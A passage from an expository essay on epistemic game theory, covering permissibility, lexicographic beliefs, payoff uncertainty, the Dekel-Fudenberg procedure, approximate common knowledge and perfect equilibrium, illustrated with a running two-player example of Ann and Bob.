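| a1D | 3 instead of 0 at (D, L) | U (2, 2, 2), M (2, 1, 2), D (3, 3, 0) | D |
| b1L | original | L (1, 1, 0), R (1, 0, 1), C (0, 3, 0) | L |
| b1R | 2 instead of 1 at (U, R) | L (1, 1, 0), R (2, 0, 1), C (0, 3, 0) | R |
| b1C | 2 instead of 0 at (U, C) | L (1, 1, 0), R (1, 0, 1), C (2, 3, 0) | C |

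All three copies of a1 have the same belief, and so do all three copies of b1:

- Ann's types: (L, b1L) ≫ (R, b1R) ≫ (C, b1C)
- Bob's types: (U, a1U) ≫ (M, a1M) ≫ (D, a1D)

In every strategy-type pair in these beliefs, the strategy is optimal for the type, so all six types fully believe in the opponent's rationality. They are also cautious. The types of Ann that Bob deems possible all hold the same belief, and he combines that belief with each of U, M and D. The first level of each belief contains only a1U or b1L, which have the original payoffs. Since the types deem only one another possible, all six express common full belief in the three conditions.

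This shows again that U is permissible for Ann and L for Bob. Copying a2 and b2 shows the same for D and R. M is optimal for a1M, but this does not show that M is permissible, because the theorem counts only strategies that are optimal for a type with the original payoffs. Bob can believe that Ann would play M if she had other payoffs, but if she has the payoffs in the table, she still rejects it.

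The type a1M is cautious, unlike the type that Bob tried to combine with M earlier, which ruled out R. M is optimal for a1M because U no longer weakly dominates M once M gives 3 against L.

### Why the theorem holds

The general construction makes one copy of a type for each group of strategies between which the type is indifferent. In the previous section, the type bL was indifferent between L and R and ranked C below them, so it would need only two copies, one for L and R and one for C. The copy for the top group keeps the original payoffs. The construction then replaces each pair (*s*, *t*) in the beliefs with *s* and the copy of *t* for which *s* is optimal.

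Suitable payoffs always exist. *Characterizing Assumption of Rationality by Incomplete Information* (Liu 2018) constructs them by assigning a payoff of 1 to the chosen strategies against every opponent strategy that has positive probability at the first level, and 0 in every other case. The chosen strategies then have an expected payoff of 1 at the first level and all others have 0, so the later levels cannot change which strategies are optimal.

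If the original type has primary belief in rationality, its first level contains only strategies that are optimal for the types they are paired with. We can therefore replace those types with copies that have the original payoffs, which gives the new type primary belief in the original payoffs. Copying also preserves caution, and every type in the new model fully believes in rationality by construction.

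For the converse, we start from a model with uncertain payoffs and merge all types of a player that have the same belief, discarding their payoffs. Suppose (*s*, *t*′) has positive probability at the first level of some type that meets the conditions. Primary belief in the original payoffs implies that *t*′ has the payoffs in the table, and full belief in rationality implies that *s* is optimal for *t*′. So *s* is still optimal after the merger, and the merged type has primary belief in rationality. At later levels, a strategy that was optimal under other payoffs may no longer be optimal, which permissibility allows. Merging a1U, a1M and a1D gives back a1, and merging Bob's three types gives back b1.

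The proof also shows that full belief in rationality rules out little by itself. Any strategy is optimal for any belief under some payoffs, so without a condition on payoffs Bob could put (M, a1M) first and play C. In any finite two-player game, common full belief in caution and rationality alone would allow every admissible strategy. Primary belief in the original payoffs makes the later rounds of elimination possible because it restricts the first level to strategies that make sense in the actual game.

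Liu presents the incomplete-information approach as a way to resolve the conflict "without sacrificing rationality", which she regards as a basic assumption of game theory. But Bob has to give up certainty about Ann's payoffs, which was also a basic assumption of the original game. Whether this is an improvement depends on the situation. Bob may well find unusual tastes easier to believe in than a slip if he hardly knows Ann, but he may find a slip more believable if they have played for years and she has often been careless.

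### Distance in place of rationality

Liu's other theorem about permissibility uses the distance between an opponent's possible payoffs and the original ones, rather than rationality. To calculate this distance, she squares the difference between the two payoff functions in each cell of the table, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The payoffs of a1M are at distance 1 from the original ones, and those of a1D are at distance 3.

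In this theorem, a strategy is permissible exactly when it is optimal for a type that has the original payoffs and expresses common full belief in caution and in two further conditions:

- **Primary belief in the nearest payoffs.** If an opponent type has positive probability at the first level, no other type that the player deems possible with the same belief has payoffs closer to the original.
- **Nearest payoffs for the best strategies.** For each opponent belief, strategies that are optimal under the original payoffs come with payoffs closer to the original than strategies that are not.

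Suppose Bob pairs M with a belief of Ann's for which M is not optimal under the original payoffs. Because he is cautious, he also pairs that belief with a strategy that is optimal. By the second condition, he combines the optimal strategy with payoffs closer to the original than those he combines with M, so the first condition excludes this pair of M and Ann's belief from his first level. Every strategy at the first level is therefore optimal under the original payoffs for the belief paired with it, as primary belief in rationality requires.

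The copies of a1 and b1 satisfy these conditions, since their distances are 0, 1 and 3 for Ann and 0, 1 and 2 for Bob. But other beliefs that explain nothing also satisfy them. Suppose Bob considers only the belief of a1 and combines U with payoffs in which (M, L) gives Ann 3, M with payoffs in which (M, L) gives her 4, and D with the payoffs of a1D. The distances are 1, 2 and 3, so he meets both conditions if he ranks the strategies U, M, D. Yet his leading hypothesis is that Ann plays U when M would be better for her. The altered payoffs in this theorem can act only as labels that put her strategies in the right order. Liu gives a similar example and shows that one can always choose payoffs that satisfy both the distance conditions and full belief in rationality.

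The theorem with rationality remains true if caution only requires Bob to combine each strategy with at least one type, but the distance theorem does not. Under this weaker requirement, Bob could combine the belief of a1 only with M and the belief of a2 only with U and D. The payoffs of a1M would then be the nearest he considers for the belief of a1, because he considers no others. He could put (M, a1M) at the first level and play C, which is not permissible.

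### Why there may be no nearest payoff function

It would be more natural to explain each strategy by the smallest change in payoffs that makes it optimal. Perea and Roy (2017), in *A new epistemic characterization of ε-proper rationalizability*, require this for ordinary probabilities. In the concept they study, a cautious player gives an opponent's strategy at most ε times the probability of any strategy that the opponent likes better. They show that the same beliefs arise when players are uncertain about payoffs, provided that the players explain each choice by a payoff function as close as possible to the original and that their beliefs about payoffs are centred on the original in a way that depends on ε.

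With lexicographic beliefs, a closest payoff function may not exist. For the type a1, M and U both have an expected payoff of 2 at the first level, and M is worse only at the second. If we raise Ann's payoff at (M, L) from 2 to 2 + *x*, M is better at the first level and therefore optimal for every positive *x*, but it is not optimal at *x* = 0. So for any payoff function that makes M optimal, another one closer to the original also does.

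This problem does not arise with an ordinary belief. Suppose Ann gives L, R and C probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, so that U has an expected payoff of 2 and M of 1.90. The nearest payoff function that makes M optimal raises M's payoffs and lowers U's just enough for the two to tie, and is about 0.08 away from the original. A tie is enough because an ordinary belief has no later level to break it. As more of the probability shifts to L, the required distance shrinks towards zero. The belief in a1 corresponds to the limit, where the required change has no smallest size.

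Comparing strategies by how small a change they need doesn't work either. In an example of Liu's, three strategies have expected payoffs of (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the second is better than the third. The second and third both tie with the first at the first level, so an arbitrarily small payoff increase makes either one optimal. For any payoff function that makes the second strategy optimal, there is one closer to the original that makes the third optimal. Liu therefore compares only the payoff functions that occur in a player's belief. This condition is weaker than Perea and Roy's, and Liu notes that it would be enough for their theorem too.

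Another problem, which Liu recognises, is that the distance measures the size of payoffs rather than the preferences behind them. Doubling all of Ann's payoffs leaves her preferences unchanged but gives payoffs at a distance of about 5.5 from the original. The payoffs of a1M are only at distance 1, although they change her best choice. Liu offers an alternative distance that counts the pairs of strategies whose ranking changes under a given belief. For a1, the original ranking is U, M, D. The payoffs of a1M reverse only U and M, so their distance is 1. Those of a1D move D above both U and M, so their distance is 2. Doubling every payoff reverses no pair, so the distance is 0. Because this distance takes only whole-number values, a nearest payoff function that supports a given strategy always exists. The theorems still hold with the alternative distance.

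In games with more than two players, each entry in a player's belief contains a strategy and a type for every opponent, so it has several distances instead of one. Liu leaves open how to combine them. The theorem with rationality does not use distances, so it avoids this problem.

### Two stronger concepts

Liu extends the two theorems in different directions. Strengthening the distance conditions gives proper rationalizability, in which a player ranks each opponent type's strategies in that type's order of preference. The condition on payoffs then applies at every level. Among opponent types with the same belief, those with payoffs closer to the original must come first, and every better strategy must be paired with payoffs closer to the original than those paired with any worse strategy.

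Strengthening the conditions of the theorem with rationality instead gives iterated admissibility. The player must rank all cautious opponent types with the original payoffs above everything else, and must include such a type for every strategy that could be optimal for a type of this kind. The same requirements apply at higher orders of belief. The first round requires Bob to include D paired with an Ann who has the original payoffs and to rank that pair above M, which b1L does not do.

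In the published version (2020), Liu describes the need for full belief in rationality as the essential difference between the two groups of theorems. In her companion paper, she asks whether one could instead characterise proper rationalizability with full belief in rationality, and iterated admissibility without it. The first half of this question should be more precise, because one can already add full belief in rationality to the conditions for proper rationalizability without changing which strategies they allow, since the copying construction satisfies it. The open question is whether there is a characterisation of proper rationalizability that needs this condition.

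### Whether choices can reveal the kind of doubt

Liu concludes that an observer who sees only a player's choice cannot tell whether the player doubts the opponent's rationality or is unsure of the opponent's payoffs. For permissible strategies, this follows from the theorem. If Bob plays L, he may be of type b1 and allow for slips by Ann, or of type b1L and allow for Ann having other payoffs.

Both of Bob's types have the belief U ≫ M ≫ D about Ann's choice, and they also agree about what Ann believes Bob will do, what she believes he believes she will do, and so on. No number of questions about strategies and beliefs about strategies would therefore let an observer tell the two types apart.

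Questions about preferences could separate types b1 and b1L. Suppose we ask Bob to assume that Ann has played M, and then ask him whether she would pay a little to have the outcome of (M, L) instead of that of (U, L). Under the original payoffs she would not, because both are worth 2 to her. Type b1 is certain of those payoffs at every level, so he answers no. Type b1L attributes M to an Ann for whom (M, L) is worth 3, so he answers yes. Repeated play could also provide evidence, since unusual tastes are likely to last and a slip may not recur.

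The equivalence also depends on Bob being willing to consider any payoffs for Ann. Suppose the numbers in the table are amounts of money and Bob is certain that Ann always prefers more money and cares about nothing else. Then U weakly dominates M no matter how she values money, so Bob can explain M only as a mistake, and the conflict returns.

Experiments show that people have preferences that money payoffs leave out, and that other people take these preferences into account. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, paid subjects to report how much they valued each outcome, what they thought their opponents valued, and what they expected their opponents to do. One of the games was the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. In a version with sharply rising payoffs, some subjects preferred to let the opponent end the game at the next move,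 which cost them money but gained the opponent much more. Selfish subjects passed early on because they correctly expected such opponents to pass back. Their choices alone might have suggested that they doubted the opponent's rationality, but their reports indicated that they passed because of what they believed about the opponent's payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. About a third of Healy's subjects had preferences that were not purely selfish, and about half of those who cooperated did so rationally, given their reported values and beliefs. Many others cooperated even though they reported that defecting was better for them whatever the opponent did. A player in such an experiment therefore has reason to be unsure of both the opponent's preferences and the opponent's rationality.

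Healy's method does not yet fully test Liu's distinction. To keep the design simple, he asked separately about the opponent's values and choice, and did not ask how the two were related. He acknowledges that this limits what the data can show about belief in rationality when subjects think their opponent may have one of several payoff functions, which is the case that matters here. Reported probabilities would also fail to detect the doubts in Liu's models. Both b1 and b1L give U probability one at the first level, so if asked for plain probabilities, both would report that Ann is certain to play U and to have the original payoffs. Only questions about what Bob would think if Ann played something else could reveal the later levels.

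## How small probabilities of doubt lead to the same strategies

A lexicographic belief ranks Bob's doubts about Ann without giving them a size. Several results show that we can also find the permissible strategies with ordinary probabilities, by giving the doubts a small positive probability and checking which choices remain reasonable as that probability shrinks.

With an ordinary belief, a tiny doubt can justify Bob choosing L but not C. He prefers L to R whenever he thinks M is more likely than D, however unlikely both are. But if M has probability *m*, he expects 3*m* from C and 1 − *m* from R, so he can choose C only if *m* is at least 1/4.

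The same calculation works in any finite game. Suppose a mixture does better than strategy *t* by at least *g* against every surviving strategy of the opponent, and worse than *t* by at most *h* against each deleted one. If the player gives the deleted strategies a total probability of *q*, the mixture's expected advantage is at least (1 − *q*)*g* − *qh*, which is positive when *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). For R against C, *g* is 1 and *h* is 3, so the threshold is again 1/4.

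If *t* is strictly dominated, *g* is positive and *t* is still deleted when the doubt is small enough, but under weak dominance *g* is zero, so no positive doubt is guaranteed to be small enough. L therefore remains a reasonable choice even though R weakly dominates it once M is deleted, because L is better than R whenever the doubt puts more probability on M than on D.

### Doubts about payoffs

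Dekel and Fudenberg applied this idea to iterated admissibility, the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. They replaced the original game with what they call an elaboration, in which chance first draws a payoff function for each player, and they then play the original game with those payoffs. Each player knows her own payoffs but does not observe anyone else's. Her strategy in the elaboration specifies what she does for each payoff function she might have.

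A sequence of elaborations converges strongly to the original game if it meets two conditions:

- the number of types and the size of the payoffs stay within fixed bounds;
- the probability that the players have exactly the original payoffs approaches one.

Their main theorem, Proposition 3.1, characterizes the strategy profiles (one strategy for each player) that survive the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure. A profile survives exactly when we can find a strongly converging sequence of elaborations and choose, in each elaboration, a profile of plans that survives iterated admissibility, so that the chosen profiles converge to the original one.

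The proof uses two types for each player. A "sane" type has the original payoffs, and a "crazy" type gets 0 whatever happens. The crazy type is not irrational, because every choice is optimal for a player who is indifferent between all outcomes. For two players, the prior probabilities are:

- 1 − 1/*n* that both are sane,
- 1/(2*n*) that only Ann is sane,
- 1/(2*n*) that only Bob is sane.

If Bob is sane, he therefore gives probability 1/(2*n* − 1) to Ann being crazy. With *n* = 10, this is 1/19. We now apply iterated admissibility to the elaboration.

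In round 1, U weakly dominates M for a sane Ann, so we delete every plan in which she plays M when sane. All choices by crazy types remain. In round 2, only a crazy Ann can still play M. A sane Bob therefore expects at most 3/19 from C and at least 18/19 from R, so we delete C for him. L stays because it ties with R when a sane Ann plays U, so which of the two is better depends on a crazy Ann's choice: L if she plays M, and R if she plays D. Later rounds delete nothing, so sane players keep U, D, L and R.

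Iterated admissibility would leave only D and R if there were no crazy types. Including them lets all four strategies survive however large *n* becomes, so even an arbitrarily small positive doubt changes the prediction. But the doubt must be small enough to exclude C. When *n* = 2, Bob thinks Ann is crazy with probability 1/3, and C is his best reply if he expects her to play D when sane and M when crazy.

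### Why the limit gives exactly these strategies

In any elaboration, a sane player's surviving plan is a best reply to a belief that gives every plan of the opponent positive probability. This belief also gives each of the opponent's original strategies positive probability, so the strategy she plays is not weakly dominated in the original game.

In later rounds, a player believes that a sane opponent uses only surviving strategies, but a crazy one can still do anything. As the probability of a crazy opponent approaches zero, her overall belief approaches her belief about sane opponents. A strategy that is optimal along the whole sequence is still optimal in the limit, so nothing strictly dominates it among the survivors. But the limiting belief may give some survivors probability zero, so the strategy may be weakly dominated among them. The procedure therefore deletes only strictly dominated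 strategies after round 1.

We still need to show that every strategy that survives the procedure can be justified. An earlier section constructed types using two beliefs for each surviving strategy *s*. The first, *p*, is a belief about the opponent's surviving strategies, and the second, *q*, has full support. Since *s* is a best reply to both beliefs, it is also a best reply to any mixture of them. Dekel and Fudenberg let sane opponents play approximately according to *p*, which corresponds to the first level of a lexicographic belief, and crazy opponents play approximately according to *q*, which corresponds to the second.

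The word "approximately" covers one technical step. Weak dominance requires the player to give positive probability to everything a sane opponent could still do, including survivors that *p* leaves out. So sane opponents play *p* with probability 1 − *b* and some full-support distribution *w* over the survivors with a small probability *b*. If a sane player thinks her opponent is crazy with probability 1/*N*, crazy opponents compensate by playing

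*q* + *b*(*N* − 1)(*q* − *w*).

This is a probability distribution for small enough *b* because *q* has full support. Averaging over sane and crazy opponents cancels the terms in *w* and leaves an exact mixture of *p* and *q*.

The result holds even if the players have different priors about how likely each type is, provided that everyone is almost sure that the others are sane, almost sure that the others are almost sure of this, and so on.

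### Small doubts of other kinds

The theorem depends much more on the original payoffs being exactly right for the sane types. Dekel and Fudenberg also consider weak convergence, which allows more strategies because players need only be almost sure that the payoffs are almost the original ones. Suppose everyone knows that M gives Ann 2 + *x* against L instead of 2. For any positive *x*, M is the best reply to L, and C is still the best reply to M. No strategy is then weakly dominated, so all six survive, however small *x* is.

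Strong convergence is appropriate when a player doubts an opponent's payoffs only if the opponent does something unexpected, because under it sane types have exactly the expected payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg find it more natural to allow the wider class of weakly converging games when testing how robust a theory is. By that test, excluding M and C is not robust, because it relies on an exact tie in Ann's payoffs.

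Another assumption is that nobody knows more about a player's payoffs than the player does. Dekel and Fudenberg note that without it, even the first round of weak deletion is no longer justified, and only repeated strict deletion remains. In this game, that would again leave all six strategies.

### Approximate common knowledge

The doubts can also be about the players' rationality and beliefs, rather than their payoffs. Börgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, assumed that players maximise expected utility, that their beliefs have full support, and that these facts are approximately common knowledge. He proved that a strategy is consistent with these assumptions if and only if it survives the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure.

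To make "approximately" precise, one says that a player *p*-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least *p*. This *p* is a number, unlike the belief *p* in the proof above. There are then two natural ways to weaken common knowledge of an event *E*:

- **Common *p*-belief.** Both players *p*-believe *E*, both *p*-believe that both *p*-believe *E*, and so on.
- **Repeated common *p*-belief.** Both players *p*-believe *E*, both *p*-believe that *E* is true and that both *p*-believe it, and so on.

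*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) explains that Börgers used repeated common *p*-belief, although Börgers called it common *p*-belief. The two differ because a player can give probability at least *p* to each of two events but less than *p* to both occurring. Suppose Ann gives probability 0.9 to *E* and 0.9 to both players 0.9-believing *E*. If she thinks the two never fail together, she gives only 0.8 to both being true. She then meets the second requirement for common 0.9-belief but not the corresponding one for repeated common 0.9-belief.

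When *p* is close to one, the difference between common *p*-belief and repeated common *p*-belief is small. Repeated common *p*-belief implies common *p*-belief. Conversely, common *p*-belief implies repeated common (2*p* − 1)-belief, because two doubts of at most 1 − *p* each add up to at most 2(1 − *p*). For example, common 0.99-belief implies repeated common 0.98-belief.

Ann and Bob can satisfy Börgers's assumptions with one ordinary belief each. Suppose Ann assigns probability 0.98 to L and 0.01 each to R and C, while Bob assigns 0.98 to U, 0.015 to M and 0.005 to D. Each is certain of the other's belief. Ann expects a payoff of 2 from U, 1.99 from M and 0.03 from D. Bob expects 0.995 from L, 0.985 from R and 0.045 from C. So U is Ann's best reply and L is Bob's.

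We can check the higher orders of belief with the definition in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025). An event *E* is common *p*-belief if there is a true event that everyone *p*-believes whenever it occurs, and whose occurrence implies that everyone *p*-believes *E*. Here that true event is that Ann plays U and Bob plays L. Whenever it occurs, each player gives it probability 0.98, and both are rational and cautious. Their rationality and caution are therefore common 0.98-belief, and also repeated common 0.98-belief. Under 0.98-belief Bob can give M probability 0.015, whereas certainty would have required him to give it probability zero.

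If *p* is too low, the conclusion fails. With *p* = 0.7, Bob may give U probability 0.5, D 0.2 and M 0.3. He then expects 0.8 from L, 0.7 from R and 0.9 from C, so he plays C. Hu (2007), in *On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality*, studies fixed levels of *p* and proves that common *p*-belief in rationality implies a corresponding property called *p*-rationalizability.

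Morris also examines a third notion, iterated *p*-belief, which follows one chain at a time: Ann *p*-believes *E*, *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes *E*, *p*-believes that he *p*-believes that she *p*-believes *E*, and so on. For any *p* between 1/2 and 1, he constructs examples in which an event is almost always iterated *p*-belief but never common *p*-belief. This gap matters for results that need infinitely many orders of belief, but not for excluding impermissible strategies in a finite game. If the procedure takes *K* rounds, a player needs only finitely many of these chains, and the doubts she has to combine at any step add up to at most *K*(1 − *p*), which is as small as one likes if *p* is close enough to one.

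These theorems count against the view that caution and common knowledge of rationality together justify iterated admissibility. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* calls that view flawed. The closest result it finds is that almost common certainty of caution and rationality leads to rationalizability with caution, which is weaker than iterated admissibility.

The different kinds of doubt may no longer lead to the same strategies in games where payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. Frick and Romm argue in *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty* that the characterization by approximate common certainty is very sensitive to the form of the doubt in such games. For example, Bob's suspicion that Ann might act strangely could be connected with his beliefs about the state.

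### Small chances of irrational play

A player may also be sure of the opponent's payoffs but allow for a small chance of irrational play, as in perfect equilibrium. Perfect equilibrium has three equivalent definitions, which differ in how they describe a best response to small perturbations. Vannetelbosch and Herings (1999), in *Refinements of rationalizability for normal-form games*, applied each definition to rationalizability and found that they lead to three different concepts. One of these, weakly perfect rationalizability, is weaker than another, Bernheim's perfect rationalizability.

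Their sequel, *The equivalence of the Dekel-Fudenberg iterative procedure and weakly perfect rationalizability* (2000), shows that the weakly perfect version allows exactly the strategies that survive the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure. A small chance of irrational play, defined this way, therefore has the same effect as a small doubt about payoffs that converges strongly. The choice of definition matters because the three versions are no longer equivalent once players' beliefs don't have to be correct.

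Liu states a similar idea in terms of types. Each type has one ordinary probability distribution over the opponent's strategy-type pairs. A type satisfies the ε-perfect trembling condition if it assigns probability at most ε to every pair in which the strategy is not optimal for that pair's type. A strategy is ε-permissible if it is optimal for some type that expresses common full belief in caution and in this condition.

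The condition limits the probability of each irrational pair but not their total probability, so it can allow strategies that are not permissible if the number of types can grow. Suppose ε is 0.01 and Bob thinks Ann may have any of fifty slightly different types, all of which have U as their optimal strategy. He can give (M, *t*) probability 0.01 for each type *t*, which gives M a total probability of 0.5. If he gives U 0.4 and D 0.1, divided equally among the types, he expects 0.9 from L, 0.5 from R and 1.5 from C. He meets the condition and still plays C, which is not permissible. A smaller ε does not help if he considers more types. To get the permissible strategies in the limit, one must either keep the set of types fixed while ε shrinks or limit the total probability of irrational pairs. Dekel and Fudenberg avoid the problem because the total probability of their crazy types vanishes.

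### Lexicographic beliefs as limits

Liu's ordered Kripke models connect the two ways of describing doubt. A Kripke model is a set of states. Each state specifies what every player does and which states each player considers possible. In an ordered Kripke model, each player also has a lexicographic belief over those states.

We can model Ann and Bob with nine states, one for each pair of strategies. In every state, each player knows their own strategy. Ann ranks the states with L first, then those with R, then those with C. Bob ranks the states with U first, then those with M, then those with D. Both play optimally only in the state (U, L), where both place (U, L) at the first level of their beliefs. This is another form of the model with types a1 and b1.

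Liu turns the ordered model into an ordinary probabilistic one by keeping the states, the strategies and the relative probabilities within each level, and giving every state outside the first level a positive probability of at most ε. A player then counts as believing an event if it contains every state she gives a probability above ε. Liu proves that, as ε shrinks, common belief in rationality in these models holds in the same states as common level-1 belief in rationality in the ordered model. The theorem assumes a cautious ordered model in which levels do not overlap and every state a player considers possible appears at some level.

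These conditions are not quite sufficient when a belief has more than two levels. Bob ranks M above D, but the conditions still allow us to give M probability ε² and D probability ε. He then expects 1 − ε from L and 1 − ε² from R, so R is better for every ε between 0 and 1, although L is optimal in the ordered model. Making each level negligible compared with the one before it fixes this. Liu states such a condition later in the same paper, when discussing proper rationalizability, which gives a state at a later level at most ε times the probability of a state at an earlier one. With M at about ε and D at about ε², L is again Bob's best reply once ε is small.

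### What lexicographic beliefs add

Lexicographic beliefs are not needed to identify the permissible strategies, because ordinary probabilities lead to the same ones. Asheim and Dufwenberg describe Brandenburger and Börgers as offering similar foundations for one procedure. Brandenburger's players take every strategy into account in a ranking, while Börgers's players do so by giving every strategy positive probability.

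A lexicographic belief is a single object that we can examine without choosing an ε. How small ε must be depends on the game, and it can also depend on the number of types, as with Ann's fifty types. The ranking also makes it easy to impose the further conditions on later levels that stronger concepts, such as proper rationalizability, require.

Ordinary probabilities have the advantage that a large payoff can outweigh a small probability. If Bob has a lexicographic belief with U at the first level, he refuses C even if it pays a million against M instead of 3. With an ordinary belief, raising the payoff to a million lowers the probability of M at which C becomes better than R from 1/4 to 1/1,000,001. If Bob thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Ann plays M, he expects 1,000 from C and less than 1 from R, so he should not ignore that chance. The limit theorems hold the payoffs fixed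 while the doubt shrinks, so they support excluding C only if Bob's doubt is already small enough given what he could gain from C.

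## Comparison with rationalizability, perfect equilibrium and proper rationalizability

Permissibility is stronger than rationalizability and weaker than proper rationalizability. Rationalizability does not require caution, and proper rationalizability restricts the later levels of a belief as well as the first. Each of the three has an equilibrium version, in which the players' beliefs about each other are correct.

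### Rationalizability

Every permissible strategy is rationalizable. We can take a model of types that supports a permissible strategy and keep only the first level of each belief. A strategy that was optimal under the whole sequence is still a best reply to the first level, so each remaining belief still assigns positive probability only to rational strategy-type pairs. Each type now has an ordinary belief and is certain that the opponent is rational, that the opponent is certain of this, and so on. Any strategy that is optimal under these conditions survives repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

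The converse fails, because all six strategies in Ann and Bob's game are rationalizable when the players need not be cautious. Only four of the nine resulting pairs of choices consist of permissible strategies, namely U or D with L or R.

Permissibility and rationalizability can differ only if some strategy in the original game is weakly but not strictly dominated. Otherwise round 1 of the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure deletes only strictly dominated strategies, as every later round does. Such a difference therefore requires ties between payoffs. These would have probability zero if payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, but the rules of a game often create them. In an ordinary auction, for example, all losing bids have the same payoff.

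### Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategy the other actually plays. Ann and Bob's game has three equilibria in pure strategies: (U, L), (M, C) and (D, R).

Neither M nor C is permissible, although (M, C) gives the players the highest total payoff in the table.

(U, R) consists of permissible strategies but is not an equilibrium, because against R Ann gets 3 from D and only 2 from U. The two choices can occur together if Ann has type a1 and Bob has type b2. Ann then expects L and Bob expects D, so both are wrong.

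A permissible strategy might not appear in any equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose Heads, Tails or Out. A player who chooses Out gets 2 whatever the opponent does. If neither chooses Out, the first player gets 3 when their choices match and the second gets 3 when they differ. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 0 in all other cases.

Every strategy is the unique best reply to some choice of the opponent, so the procedure deletes nothing and all six strategies are permissible. But the only equilibrium is for both players to choose Out. If the first player uses Heads, she must expect Heads with probability at least 2/3. For the second player to use Heads, he must expect Tails from her with probability at least 2/3. Tails must then also be a best reply for her, but she cannot expect both Heads and Tails with probability at least 2/3. The same argument rules out the other combinations.

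### Perfect equilibrium

Selten's perfect equilibrium excludes (M, C) by testing each strategy against small mistakes. A pair of strategies, pure or mixed, is a perfect equilibrium if there is a sequence of pairs of mixed strategies such that

- every mixed strategy in the sequence gives all of the player's strategies positive probability;
- the sequence converges to the original pair;
- every pure strategy used in the original pair is a best reply to each of the opponent's mixed strategies in the sequence.

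For (U, L), let Bob play R and C with probability *e* each, and L otherwise. Ann then expects 2 from U, 2 − *e* from M and 3*e* from D, so U is best for small *e*. Let Ann play M with probability *e*, D with probability *e*² and U otherwise. An earlier section showed that L is Bob's best reply to these weights when *e* is below about 0.30. So (U, L) is perfect, and so is (D, R). No sequence can support (M, C), because Bob plays R with positive probability in every such sequence.

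Blume and colleagues translated this definition into lexicographic beliefs. In their lexicographic Nash equilibrium, each player's primary belief is the opponent's strategy, and it assigns positive probability only to strategies that are optimal under the opponent's whole lexicographic belief. Without conditions on the later levels, this gives exactly the Nash equilibria. For two players, requiring the lexicographic beliefs to have full support gives exactly the perfect equilibria.

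Their proof also shows that, in a two-player game, every strategy used in a perfect equilibrium is permissible. Take one pair from the sequence of mistake-prone strategies. Let the first level of Ann's belief be Bob's equilibrium strategy and the second level be his strategy from that pair, and construct Bob's belief in the same way. Every strategy that either player uses in equilibrium is a best reply at both levels, so it is optimal. We then need only one type for each player, and both types are cautious and have primary belief in rationality. Because they deem only each other possible, they also express common full belief in both properties.

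A perfect equilibrium of a two-player game corresponds to a suitable model with one type per player. The types a1 and b1 give (U, L), and a2 and b2 give (D, R).

The second level of a lexicographic belief sometimes has to repeat strategies from the first. Blume and colleagues give a game with a single equilibrium, in which one player assigns equal probability to the opponent's first two strategies and mixes between her own two. If her second level contained only the opponent's third strategy, it would break the tie between her own strategies, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

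Besides the two pure perfect equilibria, there is a mixed one in which Ann plays U and Bob plays L and R with equal probability. Bob is indifferent between L and R if his belief has U at the first level, and M and D with equal probability at the second. The players then choose U and R together half the time, even though both have correct beliefs about the probabilities.

No Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, can produce D and L together. Ann plays D with positive probability only if R has a probability of at least 2/3, in which case she never plays M. R is then better than L for Bob. Permissibility allows this pair only because the players' expectations can be wrong.

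### What players must know to reach perfect equilibrium

Bach and Cabessa (2023), in *Lexicographic agreeing to disagree and perfect equilibrium*, ask what players must believe and know for their beliefs to form a perfect equilibrium. They call a player's lexicographic belief about the others' choices a conjecture. With two players, three conditions are enough:

- each player primarily believes that both are cautious;
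- each player primarily believes that both are rational;
- each player knows the other's conjecture.

Only the third condition goes beyond what permissibility requires. If Ann knows Bob's conjecture and primarily believes that he is rational, then every strategy to which her primary belief gives positive probability is optimal for him under his actual conjecture. The same is true of his primary belief about her. Their primary beliefs, read as mixed strategies, therefore form an equilibrium, which is perfect because both players are cautious.

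Further orders of belief in rationality are unnecessary. Permissibility requires them because Ann does not know Bob's conjecture and has to work out which conjectures he could reasonably hold. If she has type a1 and Bob has type b2, she is certain that his conjecture is U ≫ M ≫ D, but it is D ≫ U ≫ M. Their beliefs meet every requirement for permissibility but fail the third condition.

Perea had already characterised perfect equilibrium for two players in his 2012 textbook, using common full belief in caution and in primary belief in rationality, together with correct beliefs about belief hierarchies. Bach and Cabessa point out that their own conditions on caution and rationality are weaker. Their correctness condition covers only conjectures, not whole hierarchies, but it requires knowledge, which cannot be mistaken.

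With three or more players, two opponents might disagree about what the third will do, or a player might think that her opponents' choices are correlated. Perfect equilibrium allows neither, so Bach and Cabessa assume that the conjectures are common knowledge and that the players start from the same lexicographic prior. The players' beliefs then differ only because their information differs.

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 states that, with ordinary probabilities, people with a common prior cannot have different beliefs about an event if those beliefs are common knowledge. Bach and Cabessa prove that this remains true at the first level of a lexicographic belief but can fail at the second. In their example, the common prior gives state 1 probability one at the first level, state 2 probability 1/3 and state 3 probability 2/3 at the second, and state 4 probability one at the third.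 Alice learns whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, while Bob learns nothing. Whatever Alice learns, she gives the event that the state is 1 or 3 probability 1 at her first level and 0 at her second. Bob gives it 1 and then 2/3, so their second-level beliefs differ even though they are common knowledge.

The disagreement arises because Alice's information can make her skip a level of the prior that Bob still uses. Bach and Cabessa exclude such cases by assuming that, in every state, each level of the prior gives positive probability either to every player's information or to nobody's. With this assumption, their conditions imply perfect equilibrium for any number of players, and every perfect equilibrium can arise under these conditions.

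They conclude that correct beliefs are the essence of both Nash and perfect equilibrium. Equilibrium is therefore more plausible when players share a convention or have long experience with the same opponents. Two strangers who play once can reason their way to permissible strategies, but if there are several, they may not be able to work out by reasoning alone which one the other expects.

### Respect for the opponent's preferences

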